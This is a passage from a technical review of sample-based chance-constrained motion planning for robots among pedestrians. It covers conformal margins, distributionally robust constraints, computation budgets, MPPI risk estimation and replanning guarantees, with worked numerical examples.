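If no joint recordings exist, a designer can assume the worst correlation and add the standard deviations directly, which gives 0.30 + 3 × 0.20 = 0.90 metres. In Baral's test, this was about as safe as the correct model when the correlation was 0.9, but at a correlation of −0.9 the robot stopped for more than twice as long.

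### Conformal margins from past prediction errors

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin, without assuming that the model is correct. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, which would work as follows on the footpath.

1. Collect K recorded walks that the designer didn't use to fit the predictor.
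2. For each walk, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the 40 steps.
3. Sort these K errors and take the one with rank (K + 1)(1 − η), rounded up. For K = 100 and η = 0.05, this is the 96th smallest.
4. Keep the robot at least that much farther from every predicted position than the collision distance.

The guarantee requires the new walk to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the walks would not change their joint distribution. Independent walks from the same distribution satisfy this. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 possible ranks, so it stays within the margin with probability at least 96/101, or just over 95%. A poor predictor widens the margin but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

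This probability averages over possible sets of recordings. For a guarantee about one particular set, the binomial sample sizes for a fixed plan apply again. The largest of 59 errors, or the second largest of 93, gives a margin that covers 95% of walks with 95% confidence. But each error requires a recording of a real walk, which is much harder to obtain than a sample from a model. The recordings can also miss rare behaviour, since 59 of them have a 55% chance of not including something that 1% of pedestrians do.

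*CoCoNav* (2026) uses conformal regions for robots in crowds because a wrong model or a change in behaviour can invalidate regions computed from the model alone. But the basic version can be very cautious. If a pedestrian might either keep walking or stop, a single forecast may be wrong by several metres, and the margin extends that far in every direction.

The guarantee also averages over situations. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) apply the method to errors in the model of the robot's own motion, and stress that their guarantee doesn't hold for each task separately. A robot that makes a tenth of its crossings at a school gate could fail half of those and still meet a 95% target overall, if it never failed elsewhere. Their method also requires running the real robot to collect the errors.

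### When people react to the robot

Adding a margin changes the robot's path, and people may respond to the new path. If they do, the recorded walks are no longer exchangeable with future ones. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured this effect in simulated encounters in which all agents plan around one another. With three agents and a target failure rate of 10%, margins calibrated once on 1,000 interactions failed to contain the true position in 40.4% of predictions. In a two-agent setting with a target of 15%, they failed in only 0.3%, because the margins had become too wide. Some encounters ended in deadlock.

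Binny and Dixit therefore divided the recordings among several rounds. In each round, they let the robot drive with its current margins, recorded new interactions and recalculated the margins. After four rounds with three agents, the failure rate was 11.0%, or 7.1% if they also retrained the predictor in each round. Collisions fell from 2.3% of runs to 1.0% without retraining and 0% with it. The margins are guaranteed to settle only if changing them has a limited effect on behaviour. Without retraining, they began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

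Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for people's reactions before the robot uses a new plan. They assume a known bound b on how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the robot's controls. The new margin must then satisfy

new margin ≥ margin from the latest recordings + b × change in the controls

If b is 0.5 metres for each metre per second, and the new plan changes the robot's speed by at most 0.4 metres per second, the allowance is 0.2 metres. In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the predictor ignored the pedestrian's reaction. When the margins were calibrated only once, the share of walks that stayed within them fell almost to zero, against a target of 90%. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target and the margin settled at about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 metres for the invalid margin. The pedestrian left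 the predicted region by moving away from the car, so the low coverage doesn't mean that the car hit the pedestrian almost every time.

This method needs an initial margin that the designer already knows to be safe, and the simulation used 1,000 new runs for each update. The bound b is also hard to establish for real people, who may suddenly stop or run after a small change in the robot's speed.

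### Distributionally robust constraints

A distributionally robust constraint must hold for every probability distribution within some distance of the fitted one. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *U-OBCA* (2026) uses the Wasserstein distance for a chance constraint on collision avoidance and replaces the worst case over the distributions with deterministic constraints.

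In the worst case, the sampled walks that most narrowly miss the robot are moved until they collide with it. Suppose one of 100 sampled walks collides with the robot, and the next four miss it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres. If the permitted distance ε is 0.01 metres, the walks can move by a total of 100 × 0.01 = 1 metre. That is just enough to make those four collide, so the worst-case risk is 5% instead of 1%.

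For CVaR, *DR2-MPPI* derives an upper bound:

worst-case CVaR ≤ sampled CVaR + ε/η

At η = 0.05, each centimetre of ε adds 20 centimetres of clearance, because the worst case can put all the permitted movement into the worst 5% of futures. The planner applies this bound separately to each obstacle and time step.

In a simulated roundabout, 67 of 100 runs had a collision with ε = 0 and none did with ε = 0.094 metres, which adds 1.88 metres of clearance. Another risk-aware planner with a fixed margin of 1.88 metres also avoided all collisions, but its average task cost was higher (9.95 versus 7.29). A constant ε also adds a fixed margin, so its safety benefit depends on choosing the right size.

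The same study tested small drones flying towards each other, with five runs for each setting. Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 50 didn't prevent collisions with two rival planners. The robust planner had no collisions when it used 10 samples and an extra clearance of 0.17 metres. This is consistent with model error being the main problem, but five collision-free runs can't rule out a collision risk as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

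The bound is valid only if the real distribution lies within ε of the sampled one. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) notes that Wasserstein sets can shrink to a single distribution as samples accumulate, while sets based only on a mean and covariance remain conservative. But if the samples come from a model, only part of ε can shrink. *DR2-MPPI* suggests setting ε to the sum of an allowance for sampling error and one for model error, and estimating the latter from held-out prediction errors. Its experiments, however, use an ε chosen by trial and error, so the results have no probabilistic guarantee.

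A behaviour missing from the model can require a very large ε. If 6% of real pedestrians turn back and end up 2 metres from where the model would put them, the distance between the real and modelled distributions is up to 0.06 × 2 = 0.12 metres. Covering that distance with the CVaR bound at η = 0.05 adds 0.12 / 0.05 = 2.4 metres of clearance around every pedestrian, including the 94% who keep walking. It is usually better to add the missing behaviour to the model and keep ε for smaller errors.

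## Fitting the samples into the control cycle

A sample size is affordable only if the computer can draw and check the samples before the next control cycle begins. For a planner that compares candidate plans over several optimiser iterations, the number of distance checks in one cycle is roughly

candidates per iteration × iterations × N × time steps × obstacles

The computing time is this number times the time for one check, plus N times the time to draw one trajectory sample. Both parts grow in proportion to N, but only the first depends on how many plans the optimiser compares.

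### A worked budget

Suppose five pedestrians are near the footpath robot, which replans every 100 milliseconds. Sensing, tracking and a safety margin take 30 milliseconds, leaving 70. The optimiser compares 50 candidates in each of 8 iterations, over 40 time steps, so each sample needs 50 × 8 × 40 × 5 = 80,000 checks. At an assumed 5 nanoseconds each, the checks take 0.4 milliseconds. Drawing the sample takes another 0.2 milliseconds, about the time Sharma and colleagues measured for a learned predictor with five vehicles.

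At 0.6 milliseconds per sample, the robot has time for 116 samples. The binomial rule for a fixed plan allows one collision among them for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. If no collisions are allowed, the samples could support a limit as low as 2.6%. But the optimiser has chosen its plan using these samples, so neither limit is guaranteed for that plan.

A test on fresh samples gives that guarantee. The test checks only one plan, so each fresh sample takes 0.201 milliseconds, almost all of it spent drawing the sample. The table shows how many samples the search has time for after the robot sets aside time for the test.

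| Risk limit η | Fresh samples and allowed count k | Time for the test | Samples left for the search | A plan at η/2 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59, k = 0 | 12 ms | 96 | 22% |
| 5% | 181, k = 4 | 36 ms | 56 | 53% |
| 5% | 286, k = 8 | 57 ms | 20 | 71% |
| 1% | 299, k = 0 | 60 ms | 16 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,995, k = 0 | 602 ms | none | 22% |

The second row is a reasonable choice for a 5% limit. A 1% limit is barely possible, and a 0.1% limit would take six cycles for the test alone. If the robot replanned every 200 milliseconds instead, it could test a plan against the 5% limit on 577 samples, with 20 collisions allowed, and have 90 samples left for the search. A plan with a 2.5% collision probability would then pass 94% of the time.

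### How different solvers scale

Each additional sample adds more work for some solvers than for others. The table compares four approaches, including a smooth approximation from *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation* (Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter, 2019). The speeds come from different problems and computers, so they can't be used to rank the solvers.

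| Solver | Growth with N | Speed on a robot problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer particle control | At least one more yes-or-no variable per sample; exponential in the worst case | Usually offline |
| Smooth quantile approximation (Peña-Ordieres and colleagues) | Modest in their tests | No robot test |
| Sequential convex programming (Lew and colleagues) | Roughly linear from 20 to 50 samples | 30 Hz with 30 samples, projected |
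| Gradient-free search (Brudermüller and colleagues) | Linear for a fixed number of candidates | 3 Hz with 100 samples, measured |

In mixed-integer particle control, the solver decides which samples the plan may violate. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 samples out of 100, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 out of 200. A branch-and-bound solver rules out most of these choices in large groups, but not always quickly. Obstacles add more variables because the solver must also choose which side to pass on. If obstacles are modelled as rectangles, one pedestrian, 40 steps and 100 samples can require 16,000 binary variables. However, for convex problems, the solver can find the best plan for the given samples and prove that it is optimal.

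Peña-Ordieres and colleagues avoid yes-or-no variables by constraining a quantile. With 100 samples and η = 0.05, allowing five violations is the same as requiring the 95th smallest value of g to be at most zero. A different sample may take the 95th place as the plan changes, which puts kinks in the constraint. A gradient-based solver can get stuck at these kinks, and a larger sample creates more of them. They therefore smooth the jump from "no collision" to "collision" over a range of plus or minus ε. With ε = 5 centimetres and a straight ramp, an overlap of 2 centimetres counts as 0.7 of a violation and a miss by 2 centimetres as 0.3. Samples more than 5 centimetres from the boundary still count as 0 or 1.

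Smoothing the collision probability directly would be less useful, because the probability barely changes with the plan when it is close to 0 or 1. In a one-variable example, a standard solver needed 6 iterations with the quantile constraint, regardless of the bounds on the variable. With the probability constraint, it needed between 6 and 36 iterations when the variable was bounded and failed when it was not.

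Choosing ε is difficult in real time. A larger ε makes the solver faster and its solutions less variable but more cautious. Peña-Ordieres and colleagues adjust ε in up to ten bisection steps, each time solving the problem again and estimating the solution's true risk on a large separate sample. A robot would probably have to set ε in advance. A value that worked in earlier scenes doesn't guarantee that a new plan's risk is acceptable, so the final plan still needs a test on fresh samples.

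Lew and colleagues handle their CVaR constraint with sequential convex programming, which solves a series of convex approximations. They timed it on a laptop, using Python code, 20 time steps and three obstacles. The median time for ten iterations from an initial guess of zero grew roughly in proportion to the sample size. This growth is mild because each sample adds its own small group of constraints. Their figure of 30 Hz assumes that the controller starts from the previous plan and stops after one iteration. They didn't test this in a control loop, and one iteration may not be enough to satisfy the original nonconvex constraints. Thirty samples are also too few to certify a 5% limit, which takes at least 59.

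The 3 Hz figure comes from an experiment on a real robot arm that had to cross a conveyor belt while a box moved unpredictably along it. Brudermüller and colleagues planned 3 seconds ahead in 60 steps on a desktop processor, without a graphics processor (GPU). At 3 Hz, each cycle takes 333 milliseconds, or 3.3 milliseconds for each of the 100 samples. This is more than five times the figure in the worked budget, even though there was only one obstacle. Some of that time doesn't depend on N, but the comparison suggests that the budget is optimistic for research code. The program simulated the box's movements one after another, and Brudermüller and colleagues expect parallel code to be faster.

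### Sharing samples between candidates and cycles

Using one set of samples for all candidates in a cycle, as Brudermüller and colleagues do, avoids most of the sampling. In the worked budget, drawing N separate samples for each of 400 candidates would take 80N milliseconds, which exceeds the available time even at N = 1.

Sharing samples between plans also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose two plans have risks of 5% and 4%, and the riskier plan violates the constraint in every future where the safer one does. The variance of the estimated difference in risk is then about 8.7 times smaller with shared samples than with separate ones.

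Sharing samples across plans saves computing time, but the optimiser can still fit its plan to them. Separate samples would usually make this selection bias worse, because nearly identical plans, which pass or fail together on shared samples, would each get another chance to pass by luck. Even with shared samples, a guarantee requires a correction or a test on fresh samples.

A planner could also use samples from earlier cycles. Brudermüller and colleagues point out that if a plan hardly changes, its low collision counts in previous cycles are further evidence that it is safe. If a fixed plan had one collision in 100 samples in each of five cycles, the 95% upper bound on its risk would be 2.1% from all 500 samples, compared with 4.7% from one cycle. However, the older samples start from outdated positions, and the optimiser used them to choose the earlier plans. Brudermüller and colleagues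 leave deriving a bound from this evidence to future work.

### Skipping unnecessary checks

The computer can reject a candidate as soon as it has more than k collisions. Suppose the search uses 93 samples with one collision allowed, and 350 of the 400 candidates have a 20% collision risk, so they fail after ten samples on average. If the rest need all 93 samples, the number of candidate–sample pairs to check falls from 37,200 to about 8,150. Within one sample, the computer can also stop at the first collision, because the sample counts as a collision however many follow. It can also start with the samples that hit earlier candidates. These shortcuts don't change which candidates pass, so the statistical guarantee stays the same.

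But stopping early can make the search worse. When a plan exceeds the allowed count, Brudermüller and colleagues add a large penalty that grows with each extra collision, so the optimiser treats a plan with 3 collisions as closer to acceptable than one with 30. If the computer stops counting at the second collision, both plans get the same penalty. A planner can avoid this by counting a little beyond k, or by stopping early only after it has found some acceptable plans.

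The computer can also leave out obstacles that no candidate could reach. If a pedestrian is 15 metres away and walks at most 6 metres in a sampled future, a robot that can travel only 4 metres won't meet them. Samples that can't cause a collision must still count towards N. If 900 of 1,000 samples are harmless to every candidate and a plan collides in 4 of the other 100, its estimated risk is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, whereas dividing by 100 would wrongly give 4%.

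Scenario optimisation allows more pruning because the plan has to avoid every sample. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (De Groot, Brito and colleagues, 2021) separates the robot from each sampled obstacle position with a straight line, as Safe Horizon MPC does. Before the optimiser starts, the planner removes every line that doesn't border the remaining free space. Removing these lines doesn't change the solution, so the guarantee for the full number of samples still applies. This planner's guarantee covers each time step separately, under the prediction model.

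The same pruning is wrong for a rule that allows collisions with some samples. Suppose one sampled pedestrian stands directly behind another. A planner that must avoid both can ignore the one behind, but a planner that may hit the one in front still has to account for the one behind.

### Choosing a small representative set

Another way to save checks is to draw many samples and keep a small, weighted selection for the search. Kernel embedding chooses the selection by comparing whole trajectories. A kernel κ(δ, δ′) is a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for nearly identical trajectories and close to 0 for very different ones. The program looks for a few samples δⱼ and weights wⱼ that minimise

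‖ (1/N) · Σᵢ κ(δᵢ, ·) − Σⱼ wⱼ κ(δⱼ, ·) ‖²

The first sum runs over all N samples and the second over the selected samples. If the result is small, the two sets give similar averages for any function that varies smoothly with the trajectory. Sharma and colleagues use this kind of embedding in their planner. Comparing 1,000 samples with one another takes about 500,000 similarity calculations.

A collision mark is not a smooth function, because moving a pedestrian by a millimetre can change it from 0 to 1. A selection of samples can therefore match the averages of smooth functions well and still give the wrong collision count. Rare movements are especially easy to miss, because if only 5 of 1,000 samples contain a swerve, leaving out all five hardly changes most averages.

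The selected samples are also no longer independent draws, so the binomial rule doesn't apply to them with either the original or the reduced N. The robot can use them to guide the search, provided it tests the final plan on fresh samples.

The method doesn't reduce the time it takes to draw samples. In the worked budget, the robot could draw 300 samples in 60 milliseconds and check its candidates against 25 of them in another 10, but would have no time left to choose the 25 or test the result. Reduction is most useful when drawing samples is fast and checking candidates against them is slow, for example if the robot has a complicated shape.

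### Sampling before the robot starts

If drawing samples is the bottleneck, the designer can store a library of sampled walks in advance. During operation, the computer shifts and rotates them to match each pedestrian's current position and direction. For a single cycle, stored walks are as good as new ones provided that, in the prediction model, a pedestrian's movement relative to the starting point doesn't depend on the surroundings, which excludes models with reactions to other people, kerbs or traffic lights.

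Using the same small library in every cycle causes a different problem. A library of 100 walks may lack a swerve that occurs in 1% of walks. The robot would then never plan for a swerve, whereas new draws would soon include one. The remainder of the previous plan would also no longer count as fixed, because the optimiser chose it using the same library. It is better to store a million walks and pick random subsets in each cycle, one for the search and another for the test.

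A designer can also move part of the search offline. In *N(CO)²*, Saeed, Zuzuárregui and Carpin (2026) plan routes for a robot that visits valuable locations but must keep the probability of running out of energy below a limit. They train a neural network in advance to suggest the next stop. The planner then samples energy costs and accepts the stop only if the estimated failure probability, including the trip to the final destination, is within the limit. It stores the energy left in each sample so that it doesn't have to recalculate the whole route after every stop. Saeed and colleagues describe the exact mixed-integer method as an offline approach whose solution times differ by orders of magnitude. Their own check compares the sampled failure fraction with the limit and is repeated for many stops, so a finished route would need a fresh test before it had a binomial guarantee.

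### Parallel hardware

A GPU can check thousands of combinations of candidate and sample at once, because the checks don't depend on one another. Running the checks in parallel doesn't change the guarantee for a given N, as long as the samples remain independent. If a programming error gives eight parallel processes the same random seed and each draws 125 samples, the resulting 1,000 samples are not independent and contain only 125 different futures.

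Speeding up only the checks has a limited effect. If they ran 50 times faster in the worked budget, the time per sample would fall from 0.6 to 0.208 milliseconds, and the largest N that fits would rise from 116 to 336, less than three times as many. To gain more, the designer would have to speed up the prediction model as well.

### Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI

Some planners avoid drawing obstacle trajectories altogether. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) simulates many random control sequences for the robot and averages them, giving more weight to those with a low cost. The simulated robot trajectories are called rollouts. Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, added a fast estimate of collision risk to this method. With 400 rollouts and 20 time steps, the planner needs 8,000 risk estimates in every cycle. For each time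 step, it proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the rectangle that contains the robot's positions in all 400 rollouts and extends it by the collision distance r on every side.
2. It draws 20,000 random points in this rectangle.
3. At each point, it calculates how densely the prediction model places each obstacle there, and combines the values for all obstacles.
4. For each rollout, it averages the combined values over the points within r of the robot and multiplies the average by the area πr².

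The planner runs the computationally intensive third step once for all rollouts, which works well because the rollouts stay close together and their collision discs overlap. It adds the estimated risk to each rollout's cost, with a large extra penalty if the risk at any step exceeds the limit.

The 20,000 points are places where the computer evaluates a known density, like the grid points in numerical integration, rather than possible futures. If the density were constant within the collision disc, a single point would give the exact integral for one obstacle. Because the method evaluates densities, it needs a prediction model that can calculate them, while a sample average needs only a model that can generate trajectories.

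For one time step, the points can give a much more precise estimate than the same number of trajectory samples. In a rectangle of 6 by 4 metres, about 940 of the 20,000 points fall within 0.6 metres of a given robot position. If the standard deviation of the density within that disc is about equal to its mean, the relative error of the estimate is about 3%. With 940 trajectory samples, the relative error for a 5% risk would be 14%.

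But the points don't show how a pedestrian's positions at different times are related. If the risk is 5% at each of 20 steps, the risk for the whole plan could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and more points don't narrow this range. For a joint constraint, 59 whole trajectories can therefore provide a guarantee that 20,000 points per step can't. Trevisan and colleagues list the risk over the whole horizon as a goal for future work.

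The averaging in MPPI also means the final plan has no guarantee. If half of the good rollouts pass a pedestrian on the left and half on the right, their average may go straight through the pedestrian. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on replanning to break the tie. They also always include one rollout in which the robot stands still, which helps it brake if all the others fail.

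The planner was tested in simulation in a 6-metre-wide corridor, replanning 5 times a second on a laptop with a GPU. With 12 pedestrians, the robot reached the end without a collision in 98% of 100 runs, compared with 43% for MPPI without risk estimates. Computation took 97 milliseconds on average with 4 pedestrians and 114 with 12, an increase of 18% for three times as many pedestrians. The scenario planner Safe Horizon MPC took 54 to 61 milliseconds in the same tests and succeeded in 96% of runs with 12 pedestrians. However, it was written in C++, which is usually faster than the Python library used for the MPPI planner, so the times don't show which method needs less computation.

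Serfling and colleagues later ran the method at 20 Hz on a desktop computer with a much faster GPU. They again used 400 rollouts and 20,000 points per step, but with 40 steps of 0.05 seconds, which makes 800,000 points per cycle and 16 million per second. In their densest scene, however, the robot reached its goal in 50% of runs, hardly more than the 48% for MPPI without risk estimates. Their own planner, which also accounts for uncertainty about the robot's position, succeeded in 78%.

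The two studies differ in too many ways to show what the faster cycle contributed. The later one had a planning horizon half as long, poor localisation and a different definition of success, and its printed risk threshold was 95%. The later study does show that the point calculations can run at 20 Hz on a powerful desktop GPU. Serfling and colleagues leave tests on robots' smaller onboard computers to future work.

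### Dividing a fixed budget

With fixed hardware, a designer can use computing time for more samples, more candidates or faster replanning. Halving the standard error of a risk estimate takes four times as many samples. If the computer is already fully occupied when replanning at 20 Hz, this lowers the rate to 5 Hz.

With slower replanning, the robot acts on older information. If the computation takes a whole cycle, the robot may not react to a pedestrian's turn until almost two cycles after it happens. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres in two cycles at 20 Hz, 60 centimetres at 5 Hz and 1 metre at 3 Hz. The planner can account for the delay by starting its predictions from the time of the measurement. The predictions are then more spread out when the robot begins to follow the new plan, so the robot has to keep more distance.

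Additional candidates help until the search reliably finds a good plan. If 2% of random candidates are both safe and nearly as fast as the best plan, 100 candidates include at least one of them 87% of the time, and 400 almost always include one. Starting the search from a good guess, such as the previous plan, can reduce the number needed. More candidates also increase the selection bias, but testing the chosen plan on fresh samples removes it.

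There is little experimental evidence on how best to divide the budget. Brudermüller et al. found that collisions in their simulations became rarer as N grew, but they assumed a fixed replanning rate of 4 Hz instead of letting larger samples slow replanning. Their simulations therefore measure the benefit of more samples but not the effect of slower reactions. Trevisan et al. and Serfling et al. each report results for a single combination of rollouts, points and replanning rate.

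A designer can fill this gap by simulating a robot that keeps following its old plan for as long as the real computer would need to find a new one. A sensible first step is to set the cycle time from how quickly people near the robot can change direction. The fresh test comes next, because η and the desired pass rate determine its size, and the search gets whatever time is left. These times should come from the slowest cycles on the robot's own computer, since half of all runs take longer than a median like the one Lew and colleagues report.

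The robot can also check its current plan more often than it replans. In the worked budget, 93 fresh samples for one plan take 19 milliseconds, which fits into a 20 Hz loop if enough processor time is free. A strict test at that rate would stop the robot too often, since a plan with a 2.5% risk fails it about two times in three. An alarm that triggers braking only after more than 10 collisions in 93 samples would almost never interrupt such a plan. If a pedestrian's turn raised the risk to 20%, the alarm would trigger braking at the next check about 98% of the time.

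## From the risk of one plan to the risk of a whole run

A run is one complete journey from start to goal. The footpath robot replans every 0.1 seconds, so a 10-second crossing consists of 100 short segments, each from a different plan. The risk limit η applies to each whole plan, but the collision rate of the run depends only on the segments the robot drives.

### Adding up the executed segments

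Suppose a run consists of 100 executed segments, each with an independent 0.1% collision risk. The risk of the run is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, even though every plan may meet a 5% limit. The limit doesn't control where in a plan the risk lies. If every plan had its full 5% in the first segment, which is the one executed, 99.4% of runs would end in a collision.

Replanning usually reduces the robot's risk, because most of a plan's risk lies in its later seconds, and the robot revises that part before reaching it. Suppose a pedestrian 3 seconds away stops in the robot's path in 4% of futures. The planner counts this risk in perhaps twenty successive plans, but it may never cause a collision, because if the pedestrian does stop, the robot sees this and drives round them.

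Serfling and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that observed collision rates are often much lower than the limit. Brudermüller and colleagues found the same in their experiments, which they attribute to their planner guarding against collisions far beyond the part of the plan that the robot executes. They suggest giving later time steps less weight in the constraint.

A guarantee for the whole run is harder to get. A robot that drove each 4-second plan to its end would need three plans for a 10-second crossing. If each plan had a risk of at most 5%, the total risk would be at most 15% by Boole's inequality. Replanning 100 times during the crossing normally makes the robot safer, but the same inequality then gives a bound of 500%, which is useless.

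A designer could instead limit the risk of each executed segment. By Boole's inequality, limiting each of 100 segments to a 0.05% risk keeps the total within 5%, but even the smallest binomial test of that 0.05% limit needs 5,990 samples in every cycle. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that such limits become extremely strict on long missions because they ignore the correlation between violations at different times. For robot arms, *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) derives a bound on the collision probability over all planning cycles.

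### A fresh draw in every cycle

Drawing new samples in each cycle keeps one unlucky draw from affecting every cycle, but it also gives a bad plan many chances to pass. Suppose the robot tests the same plan, with a true risk of 6%, in 100 successive cycles, using N = 100 and k = 1. The plan has a 1.5% chance of passing each test, and therefore a 78% chance of passing at least once.

If the robot used one draw for the whole run, it would follow the bad plan throughout in 1.5% of runs. With a fresh draw each cycle, it follows the bad plan at some point in 78% of runs, but only for 1.5 cycles out of 100 on average. Fresh draws are much better if the robot can undo a tenth of a second of motion, but they help less if one cycle of the bad plan takes it off the kerb and into the path of a bicycle.

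Drawing new samples each cycle can also make the robot switch between routes. Suppose it can pass in front of a pedestrian or behind, each route has a 2% risk, and the front route is slightly faster. With N = 100 and k = 1, each route passes the sample test 40% of the time. If the two results are independent, the robot chooses the front route in 40% of cycles, the rear route in 24%, and neither in 36%. It would change its decision in about two cycles out of three, although nothing about the pedestrian has changed. With 1,000 samples and k = 38, both routes pass over 99% of the time, and the robot almost always stays with the faster one.

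Brudermüller and colleagues don't report how often their robot switched routes, but Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues warn in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2013) that unlikely outliers in a draw can make a controller behave erratically. In their simulation of a linear system, the standard deviation of the cost per step was 0.54 when the controller had to satisfy the constraints for all 19 samples, and 0.37 when it drew 5,723 samples and discarded 500.

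A simple remedy is to keep the previous plan unless it fails a test on the new samples or a new plan is faster by a set margin.

### Pooling the samples of similar plans

If successive plans are nearly the same, samples from earlier cycles also support the current one, but the formula that Brudermüller and colleagues give overstates this support. When each of ℓ identical plans has at most k collisions in N samples, the formula allows at most k collisions in all ℓN samples. The counts add up, so the correct maximum is ℓk. For five cycles with N = 100 and k = 1, the formula gives a 95% upper bound on the risk of 0.9%, but the correct maximum of 5 collisions gives 2.1%.

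Their formal guarantee for a single cycle, a risk of at most η + ε, doesn't use pooling. It is demanding to assume that only a small fraction ε of futures hits some candidate plans but not others. For example, suppose the clearance between robot and pedestrian is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the previous plan has a 5% risk, and the optimiser may shift this plan sideways by a limited distance.

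| Permitted shift in each direction | Futures that hit some candidates but not all (ε) | Guaranteed limit η + ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 5 cm | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| 20 cm | 15% | 20% |

The guarantee is useful only if the plan changes very little. In this example, however, the candidates differ only in passing distance, so the ordinary binomial count needs no correction. This probably explains the planner's good results better than the assumption does.

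The assumption is least plausible when the robot has a safe alternative. Brudermüller and colleagues added a candidate plan to their robot experiment in which the robot waits where it is. If the obstacle never reaches that position, every future that leads to a collision under any of the plans where the robot moves is collision-free under the waiting plan, so all of these futures count towards ε.

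### Replanning experiments

Brudermüller and colleagues tested the full control loop in three simulated environments with four or five moving obstacles. The planner was given the obstacles' exact current positions and drew its samples from a random-walk model that matched the simulation. It used 100 samples and 95% confidence, replanned at 4 Hz and planned 5 seconds ahead. The researchers simulated 1,000 runs for each combination of environment and risk limit, with each run lasting at most 100 cycles, or 25 seconds.

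With η = 0.05, there were no collisions. If each plan had carried a 5% risk spread evenly over its 5 seconds, a run of 20 cycles would have had a 4.9% collision risk, or about 49 collisions in 1,000 runs. The reduced count makes plans safer than the limit requires, but the 2.2% average risk from the offline test with 100 samples would still lead to about 22 expected collisions. The rest of the difference probably comes from replanning.

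At η = 0.8, about half of the runs in the hardest environment ended in a collision. Brudermüller and colleagues judged η = 0.4 a good compromise between speed and safety in these simulations. A 40% collision rate would be unacceptable, so η served here as a setting to tune by its effect on whole runs.

Zero collisions in 1,000 independent runs show with 95% confidence that the collision rate in that environment is below 0.3% per run. At that rate, a robot that makes 200 crossings a day could still collide about three times in five days. Pooling all 3,000 runs lowers the bound to 0.1%, but only for an equal mix of the three environments. Neither bound covers errors in the prediction model or in the measured positions.

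The researchers used the same environments to compare the acceptance rules at η = 0.2, where the CVaR rule amounted to a 12% limit. The table lists the number of collisions each rule allows at three example sample sizes. The corrected rule uses 99% confidence.

| N | Simple comparison | Confidence-corrected | CVaR of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 170 | 120 |

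These counts help explain why only the corrected rule worked well with few samples, while the simple comparison matched it at larger N and the CVaR rule reached the goal less often. At large N, collisions became rare under all three rules even though the limit was 20% per plan, so the experiment shows more about the benefit of replanning than about the accuracy of any rule.

In the conveyor-belt test with a real robot arm, the box moved at 5 centimetres per second and reversed direction at random. The arm could pass in front of the box, pass behind it or wait. Over 70 runs with various risk limits, the arm crossed faster at higher limits, and collisions stayed rare even at very high limits. The collision rate was lower at η = 0.2 than at η = 0.1, which Brudermüller and colleagues attribute to the small number of runs. Even 70 collision-free runs at a single limit would show only that the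 collision rate is below 4.2%.

### Limiting the average violation rate over time

Schildbach and colleagues prove a result about the closed loop, meaning the path that the system actually follows as it replans. Their controller satisfies the constraints for every sample, applies the first control and draws new samples in the next cycle. For any current state, the probability of a violation at the next step, averaged over the draw, is at most

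ρ / (N + 1)

where ρ is the largest number of samples that can determine the solution through the constraint on the next step. It is at most the number of control inputs, however long the horizon is. The designer chooses N so that this value is at most the permitted violation rate. Since the bound holds at every state, it also holds for the expected share of time steps with a violation. Over an infinitely long run, the actual share stays within the limit with probability one.

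This needs very few samples, because an unlucky draw may produce a risky control as long as other draws compensate. With ρ = 2 and a limit of 10%, N = 19 is enough. In a simulation of 10,000 steps, 9.87% of steps violated the constraints. Schildbach and colleagues report that earlier scenario methods needed about 400 samples for the same problem and produced violations in only 0.05% of steps.

The proof assumes that:

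- the system is linear, and its disturbances are independent and identically distributed over time;
- the controller can measure the state at every step;
- the cost, the set of permitted controls and the set of permitted states are convex;
- every optimisation problem during the run has a solution.

Robot navigation among pedestrians doesn't meet several of these conditions, because the free space around a person isn't convex and a pedestrian's movements are correlated over time. A time average is also the wrong measure for collisions. In runs of 100 steps, an average violation rate of 0.1% could mean one step of contact in 10% of runs, or ten steps of contact in 1% of runs. The result suits applications such as heating a building, where a room that is occasionally too cold does little harm.

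### Whether a valid plan will still exist

A controller is recursively feasible if a valid plan in one cycle guarantees that there will be one in the next. The footpath robot has no such guarantee, because the pedestrian may turn towards it, or an unlucky draw of samples may make it reject a plan that is still safe. Brudermüller and colleagues acknowledge that their planner isn't recursively feasible either.

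For linear systems, the usual solution is to ensure that the rest of the old plan remains valid. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) starts each new optimisation from the state the previous plan predicted instead of the measured state. It calculates its safety margins before operation, so a new measurement can't invalidate the rest of the old plan. It also guarantees that the path the system actually follows satisfies a joint chance constraint. Schießl and colleagues' feasibility proof for CVaR constraints likewise starts from a solution for the average starting state. These methods don't carry over directly to pedestrians, because a constraint on the distance to an obstacle isn't linear.

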